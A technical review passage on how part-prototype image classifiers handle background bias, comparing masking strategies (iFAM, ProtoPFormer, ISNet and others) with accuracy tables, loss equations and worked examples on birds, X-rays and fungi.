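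When a model is given too many parts, some of its object parts can end up on the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, where they tested iFAM, a successor to PDiscoFormer, on photographs of cats and dogs. The training set mostly showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while all the test photographs were taken indoors. With eight parts, one object part consistently matched indoor furnishings. Excluding it raised accuracy on dogs, the harder group, from 78.8% to 81.7%. With four parts, accuracy on dogs was 88.6% without excluding any part.

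The model assigns every patch to one of its learned parts, so it may label an unfamiliar background object as a wing if the object looks more like a wing than like the backgrounds in the training set. The 2025 paper addresses this by treating a patch as background if it lies further from its part's vector than 97% or 99% of the patches assigned to that part in training. This raised accuracy on birds in unfamiliar surroundings by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

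### Background information inside the object parts

Even a perfectly placed background part may not prevent the background from influencing the decision, because the cells on the bird have large receptive fields. Van der Klis and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2023.

The 2025 paper measured the consequences on Waterbird200, which places the birds from CUB on unfamiliar backgrounds. All the models in the table use DINOv2, and those in the last three rows differ mainly in where the mask comes from and when the network applies it.

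| Model | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy on Waterbird200 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 unchanged, with a simple classifier | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| PDiscoFormer, 8 parts | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| Mask from a segmentation model, applied to the final vectors | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Mask from a segmentation model, applied to the input | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| iFAM, 8 parts, mask applied to the input | 90.4% | 86.2% |

PDiscoFormer was no more robust than a classifier with no background part. Any imprecision in its part maps can't be the main reason, because a mask from a segmentation model trained on human annotations of the birds' outlines did slightly worse when the network applied it to the final vectors. Applying such a mask to the input raised accuracy by 14 points. The model with the masked input lost only 2.6 points between the two datasets, so cutting and pasting the birds can't account for much of the other models'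 losses.

iFAM uses PDiscoFormer's parts to choose the patches and then classifies the image in a second pass that excludes the background patches. In the first pass, the model can still use the surroundings to find the bird.

Chest X-rays show how hard it is to correct a model whose parts share information. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat it. PDiscoFormer's AUROC was 0.926 overall but only 0.481, about the same as guessing, for the hardest group of scans. Removing a part did not change the result for that group. In iFAM, removing the part that covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear, raised the hardest group's AUROC from 0.659 to 0.673 but lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.906. A reserved background part is also unlikely to capture a tube in the middle of the chest, because the tube lies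 within the body.

Information also leaks between the parts of an object. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of a bird's head or wing from the vector of one part. With DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, the wrong part's vector predicted the attributes almost as well as the right part's. Some of this is expected, because a bird with a black head may well have black wings. To separate real correlation from leakage, the researchers also processed each part's patches in isolation, and the leakage fell substantially. A heatmap that correctly outlines the wing can therefore reflect evidence from the head.

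The 2026 model also changes how training separates the background from the object. PDiscoFormer had pushed all the part vectors away from one another, including those of the head and the wing, which naturally share colours and textures. The new loss lets the object parts keep what they have in common and separates each of them from the background vector $v_{\mathrm{bg}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{sep}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos^2(v_{\mathrm{bg}},v^k)$$

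The loss is zero if the background vector is at right angles to every object part's vector. But two vectors can be at right angles and both still change when the bird moves from water to land, so the loss can't guarantee that the object parts are free of background information. The model's second pass guarantees this by processing each part's patches separately.

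## Removing the background before the parts are compared

A model with a reserved background part still compares every patch of the photograph with its object parts. Other models discard the background patches first, so that those patches can't match a prototype or help to form one. This works only if the model identifies the background patches correctly and the vectors of the remaining patches don't already contain information about the discarded ones.

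### Selecting patches by attention

In *ProtoPFormer*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) started from the problem that ProtoPNet's prototypes, when placed on top of a vision transformer, produced heatmaps scattered over both the bird and the background. In the 2024 conference version, Xue and colleagues attribute this to the patch vectors, which resemble one another much more in a transformer than in a convolutional network, so a prototype close to one patch vector is close to many.

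ProtoPFormer uses the transformer's attention to choose patches. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, and these weights are the attention. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the whole image. To estimate how much each patch influenced the class token, ProtoPFormer multiplies the attention through the layers, a method known as attention rollout. If $A_h^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, where the $H$ heads are parallel sets of weights, then

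$$A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h^{(l)},\qquad R^{(l)}=A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the share of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged. The class token's row of $R$ contains the influence of every patch, including influence that passes through other patches. Suppose the attention from a bird patch to a leaf patch is 0.5 in one layer, and the attention from the class token to the bird patch is 0.3 in the next. This route adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the leaf's influence, even if the class token does not attend to the leaf directly.

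The model keeps the 81 most influential of 196 patches for birds and dogs, and the 121 most influential for cars. The mask is crude because these numbers don't change with the size of the object. If a bird covers 40 patches, at least 41 background patches remain, and if it covers 120, the mask removes at least 39 patches of bird. Attention is also high on whatever helps the classification, so sea that predicts an albatross may rank near the top. Xue and colleagues mention earlier work that found attention weights an unreliable guide to why a model made a prediction.

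ProtoPFormer compares the remaining patches with ten local prototypes per class. It compares the class token with separate global prototypes, ten per class for birds and five for dogs and cars. The class score is a weighted sum of the local and global results.

An additional loss keeps each local prototype in one place and apart from the others of its class. Let $x_i$ be the position of patch $i$, $s_i$ its similarity to the prototype, and $\gamma_i$ 1 for a surviving patch and 0 otherwise. The centre of the prototype's similarity map is

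$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i}$$

and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, weighted in the same way, describes the spread around it. For $m$ local prototypes in a class, the two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\mu}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j\neq k}\max\big(2-\lVert\mu_j-\mu_k\rVert^2,\,0\big),\qquad L_{\sigma}=\mathrm{tr}\big(\max(0,\Sigma-1)\big)$$

If positions are measured in patches, the first part penalises two centres side by side but not two diagonal neighbours, so the prototypes only have to be about 23 pixels apart. The second part penalises scattered maps. If a prototype's similarity is split equally between two patches four columns apart, the horizontal variance is about 4, which is 3 above the threshold. Neither part refers to the object, so a compact spot of sea that survived the mask would satisfy both.

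The table shows accuracy with DeiT-S, one of three transformers in the experiments. ViT-Net combines a transformer with a decision tree of prototypes.

| Model | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without prototypes | 84.3% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| ViT-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |

ProtoPFormer was more accurate than the plain transformer on all three datasets with all three transformers, so discarding patches did not reduce accuracy here. But the comparison changes the mask, the global branch and the concentration loss together, so the gain can't be attributed to the mask alone. ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds was only about a quarter of a point below the plain transformer's, although its heatmaps were poor.

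Xue and colleagues also showed 186 people the heatmaps of five models and asked them to choose the correct explanation. They chose ProtoPFormer's 57% of the time and no other model's more than 10%. This is good evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

The local heatmaps may not fully explain the classifier's score, for two reasons. First, in the paper's example of an indigo bunting, the two branches contribute 14.22 and 18.02 points to a total of 32.24, so a user who sees only the local heatmaps misses a large share of the score. Second, the mask cuts the connection between the bird and its background only in the transformer's last layer, after all the earlier layers have freely mixed information between patches.

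### Building prototypes from foreground patches

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, use the mask when they form the prototypes. Their prototypes are averages of real patch vectors instead of vectors that training adjusts by gradients. DINOv2 supplies the patch vectors, and a foreground module gives each patch a 1 if it belongs to the object and a 0 if it belongs to the background. The method then sorts the $N$ foreground patches of a class into $K$ clusters, one for each prototype. If $S_{ik}$ is the similarity of patch $i$ to prototype $k$, and $A_{ik}$ is 1 when the patch belongs to that prototype, it solves

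$$\max_A\sum_{i,k}A_{ik}S_{ik}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_k A_{ik}=1,\quad\sum_i A_{ik}\approx\frac{N}{K}$$

Each prototype then moves towards the average of its patches. The second condition gives every prototype roughly the same number of patches, which prevents all the patches from ending up in one cluster.

This condition makes the mask important. Suppose a photograph has 256 patches, 64 of them on the bird, and the class has five prototypes. Without a mask, each prototype receives about 51 patches, and the 192 background patches fill nearly four of the five prototypes. With a perfect mask, each prototype receives about 13 patches of bird. One drawback is that the condition divides the bird by area, so a large belly may get two prototypes while a small beak shares one with the rest of the head.

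In a second stage, the prototypes stay fixed, and training adjusts only their weights and a few layers added to DINOv2. One loss term pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of the same class.

The supplement to *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* compares three existing methods for producing the mask. PaPr thresholds the features of a small convolutional network, and attention rollout works much as it does in ProtoPFormer. The third method thresholds the first principal component of the patch vectors, which is the direction in which they vary most. Stability measures whether a prototype stays on the same part of the bird when the image changes slightly, while consistency, as before, is measured across different photographs.

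| Foreground mask | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 82.9 | 94.2 | 88.4% |
| PaPr | 51.0 | 82.3 | 97.2 | 88.8% |
| Attention rollout | 61.9 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 90.8% |
| First principal component | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8% |

The best mask more than doubled consistency and added 2.4 points of accuracy. This result is stronger evidence that the mask helps than ProtoPFormer's results, because only the mask changed.

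The distinctiveness score hardly changed. It equals 1 minus the average overlap between boxes of fixed size drawn around each prototype's strongest match. Zhu and colleagues recognise that five prototypes on five separate patches of sky would get a perfect score, so they add a comprehensiveness score, which measures how well the combined area of a class's heatmaps matches the outline of the object.

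On cars, the method reached 93.6% accuracy with the base version of DINOv2 and five prototypes per class, compared with 86.8% for ProtoPNet and 91.5% for the best rival. On dogs, it reached 88.6%, compared with 84.9% for ProtoPNet and 88.1% for the best rival. With the small version of DINOv2, the best rival was a percentage point ahead on cars.

However, the mask acts only on the training photographs. When the model classifies a new photograph, it takes the maximum similarity over all the photograph's patches, including those in the background. A prototype of a grey wing can therefore match a grey rock, even though it can't have formed from patches of rock. The heatmap would then correctly highlight the background.

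### Early and late masking

Both models apply their masks to vectors that have already passed through most or all of the network. Because of the large receptive fields, a vector inside the mask can contain information from outside it. Suppose a bird patch ends up with the vector $0.8\,b+0.2\,w$, where $b$ comes from the bird and $w$ from the water around it. Removing the water patches leaves $0.2\,w$ in every such bird patch.

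Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained a segmentation network on CUB's bird outlines and used its masks in two ways. If $x$ is the image, $m$ the mask, $m'$ the same mask at the size of the final grid, $h$ the feature extractor and $g$ the classifier, the two versions are

$$y_{\text{early}}=g\big(h(x\odot m)\big),\qquad y_{\text{late}}=g\big(h(x)\odot m'\big)$$

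Early masking blackens the background before the network processes the image, while late masking blanks out the background's vectors afterwards. The models were trained on CUB and tested on the same species pasted onto other backgrounds. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | What training adjusts | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
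| ConvNeXt-B | classifier only | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | whole network | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | classifier only | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B | whole network | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

Late masking worked almost as well as early masking in the unchanged convolutional network, where a cell's vector still depends mostly on the pixels near it. It made no difference in the unchanged transformer. Training the whole network widened the gap between early and late masking in both cases. One likely reason is that training can add background information to the bird's own vectors, which a late mask does not prevent.

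Masking earlier also worked better within the convolutional network. The small ConvNeXt's accuracy on the new backgrounds was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with it one stage earlier and 88.0% with it on the image. The largest ConvNeXt gained almost nothing from masking one stage earlier, but nearly 9 points from masking the image.

The result for the transformer depends heavily on which vectors the classifier uses. The table's figures are for a classifier that receives both the class token and the average of the patch vectors. Given only the patch average, the fully trained transformer reached 84.5% with a late mask and 89.2% with an early one. The class token summarises the whole image, so background information can easily reach the classifier through it. A part-based model on a transformer should therefore leave the class token out of the class score, but ProtoPFormer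 includes it.

iFAM, the 2025 successor that finds its own parts and classifies the image in a second pass, builds early masking into the attention. Where either of two patches lies outside the mask, Aniraj and colleagues add $-\infty$ to their attention score before the network converts scores into weights, which makes the weight exactly zero in every layer. Their ablation shows what each ingredient contributes. The first column gives accuracy for birds on new backgrounds, and the second for the harder group of cats and dogs. Every version has four parts unless the table says otherwise.

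| Version | Birds | Cats and dogs, harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Without the second pass | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Soft masks instead of hard ones | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One part, without the losses that shape parts | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| Second-pass network left unchanged in training | 83.7% | 85.0% |

The second pass matters most. A soft mask, which gives background patches a small weight instead of zero, lets some of their information through but lowered the score on birds by only 0.4 points.

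Soft masks did far more harm in the 2026 follow-up on chest X-rays. Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the area a radiologist had marked. The share was 58% with late masking, 28% with a second pass and soft masks, and 76% with hard masks and a training method that calculates the gradients as if the masks were soft. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the parts strictly separate. But hard masks without this training method separate the parts just as strictly and reached only 56%, so the improvement seems to require both separation and a way for the second pass to correct the masks during training.

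The second pass roughly doubles the computation. At test time it can skip the masked patches, which should recover some of the cost.

### Penalising relevance on the background

A model can also learn to ignore the background without ever removing it. ISNet, by Bassi and colleagues, needs masks only during training. At each training step, it calculates a heatmap of the classifier's decision with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method on which PRP is based, and penalises relevance that falls outside the object. In simplified form, if $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

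$$L=L_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda\sum_i(1-m_i)\,|R_i|$$

The absolute value matters because background can count against a class as well as for it. After training, the classifier works on whole photographs without a mask or a second pass, so it takes less computation to run than iFAM, and a segmentation error can't cut off a wing.

The drawback is that ISNet gives a weaker guarantee than iFAM. In iFAM, the pixels of a masked patch cannot enter the second pass, whatever the network has learned. ISNet only penalizes relevance on the background of the training images, and it measures that relevance with a heatmap. If the heatmap is wrong, training can improve it and leave the classifier's use of the background unchanged.

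For example, suppose a network has a water feature of strength $w$ that adds $\min(1,w)$ to the albatross score, and the penalised heatmap shows how strongly a small change in each pixel affects that score. At $w=0.5$, more water raises the score, so the heatmap lights up over the water and the loss penalises it. Training can respond by strengthening the feature until $w=3$. The feature's contribution then stays at 1 under small changes, so the heatmap is dark over the water. The penalty is zero, but replacing the water with grass would still lower the albatross score by 1.

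LRP would detect this particular trick because it divides up the score itself, including the point that came from the water. That makes it a better choice than a plain gradient, but doesn't prove that LRP is faithful in every network. IAIA-BL's penalty is open to a similar objection, since it acts on enlarged similarity maps whose cells may describe pixels elsewhere. Aniraj and colleagues make the general point in the 2025 paper that aligning explanations with object masks doesn't guarantee that only the highlighted areas affect the decision.

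If training penalises a heatmap for highlighting the background, the heatmap can no longer show whether the classifier ignores the background. It will be dark there even if the classifier still uses the background. The developer needs a test that doesn't use the heatmap, such as pasting the objects onto new backgrounds.

### When the background is good evidence

All of these methods assume that the background should not count, which is often wrong in biology. Some fungi look nearly identical but grow on different material, so a person identifying one will check whether it is growing on dead wood or soil. Aniraj and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that older vision systems modelled context explicitly because it can separate categories that otherwise look the same.

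Suppose two equally common mushroom species look the same in photographs, but the first grows on wood in 90% of its photographs and the second in 10%. A mushroom photographed on wood then has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90% probability of being the first species. A model that masks the wood can't tell the two species apart, so it has only a 50% chance of being right.

The wood becomes misleading if its link to the species changes. In another region, the second species might grow on wood half the time. The correct probability of the first species would then be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64%, but the model would still give 90%. Whether to remove the background therefore depends on where people will use the model. Habitat is useful evidence if it stays the same, but a hospital's scan labels can mislead the model at the next hospital, where the labels will be different.

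Most of the accuracy figures come from birds, so they are inconclusive. In the 2023 study, early masking raised accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs from 89.4% to 91.4% for the fully trained transformer and from 89.6% to 90.3% for ConvNeXt-B. Evidently plumage is enough to identify most of these species and habitat adds little, but this may not be true of fungi.

Masking did reduce accuracy in some settings:

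| Model | Test photographs | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, mask added only at test time | CUB | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, only the classifier trained on masked images | CUB | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 compared with iFAM | ImageNet | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| DINOv2 compared with iFAM | ImageNet-9 | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The first loss mostly reflects a convolutional network's poor performance on images with black surroundings, which were absent from its training data. A developer who adds a mask to a trained classifier should expect a similar loss. iFAM's losses are small, and in return its background gap on ImageNet-9 was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2.

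A compromise is to keep the context but report it separately. *Beyond Patches* shows how this can go wrong. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Beyond Patches*, describe PCMNet, a classifier that finds parts such as a car's lights and scores named variants of them, such as square lights. To keep useful details that belong to no part, it adds a vector $g$ taken from the background and the rest of the object:

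$$o=W_1^{\top}z+W_2^{\top}g+b$$

The scores $z$ have prototypes that a user can inspect, but $g$ has none. Suppose one class gets 6 points from $z$ and 5 from $g$, while its rival gets 8 and 1. The first class wins by 11 to 9, although everything the user can inspect favours the rival. For fungi, giving the substrate its own prototypes would be better, because the explanation could then list "on dead wood" with the points it added.

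### What the outline gives away

Even a perfect early mask leaves some information about what it removed, because its edge follows the object's outline. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, networks classified black silhouettes far better than chance. Shape is usually fair evidence about an object, but iFAM's first pass determines the outline after processing the whole photograph, so the surroundings can influence which patches are kept.

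In an extreme case, the first pass could encode the class in the mask, keeping only the top left corner of the photograph for every albatross and only the bottom right for every crow. The second pass could then tell the two apart by the position of the surviving patches, regardless of what the birds look like. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that earlier models with a learned mask could hide class information in this way. Their losses for compact, consistent parts make such a code much harder to learn, and accuracy fell considerably without these losses. Still, the claim that masking makes it impossible to exploit the background is too strong, because it holds for the pixels in the second pass but not for the shape of the mask.

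Blurring the surroundings softens the edge. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this in a system that flags images unlike those it knows. For each part with mask $m$, they build the image

$$x_{\text{part}}=x\odot m+\mathrm{Blur}(x)\odot(1-m)$$

Blurring the background avoids a sharp black border, but blurred sea is still blue, so the network still receives the colour of the habitat. Replacing the background with black hides that colour but sharpens the object's outline. A developer can measure how much the outline and the remaining background reveal by filling the object with a uniform grey and classifying the result. If the accuracy stays well above chance, the outline or what remains around it is enough to identify some of the classes.
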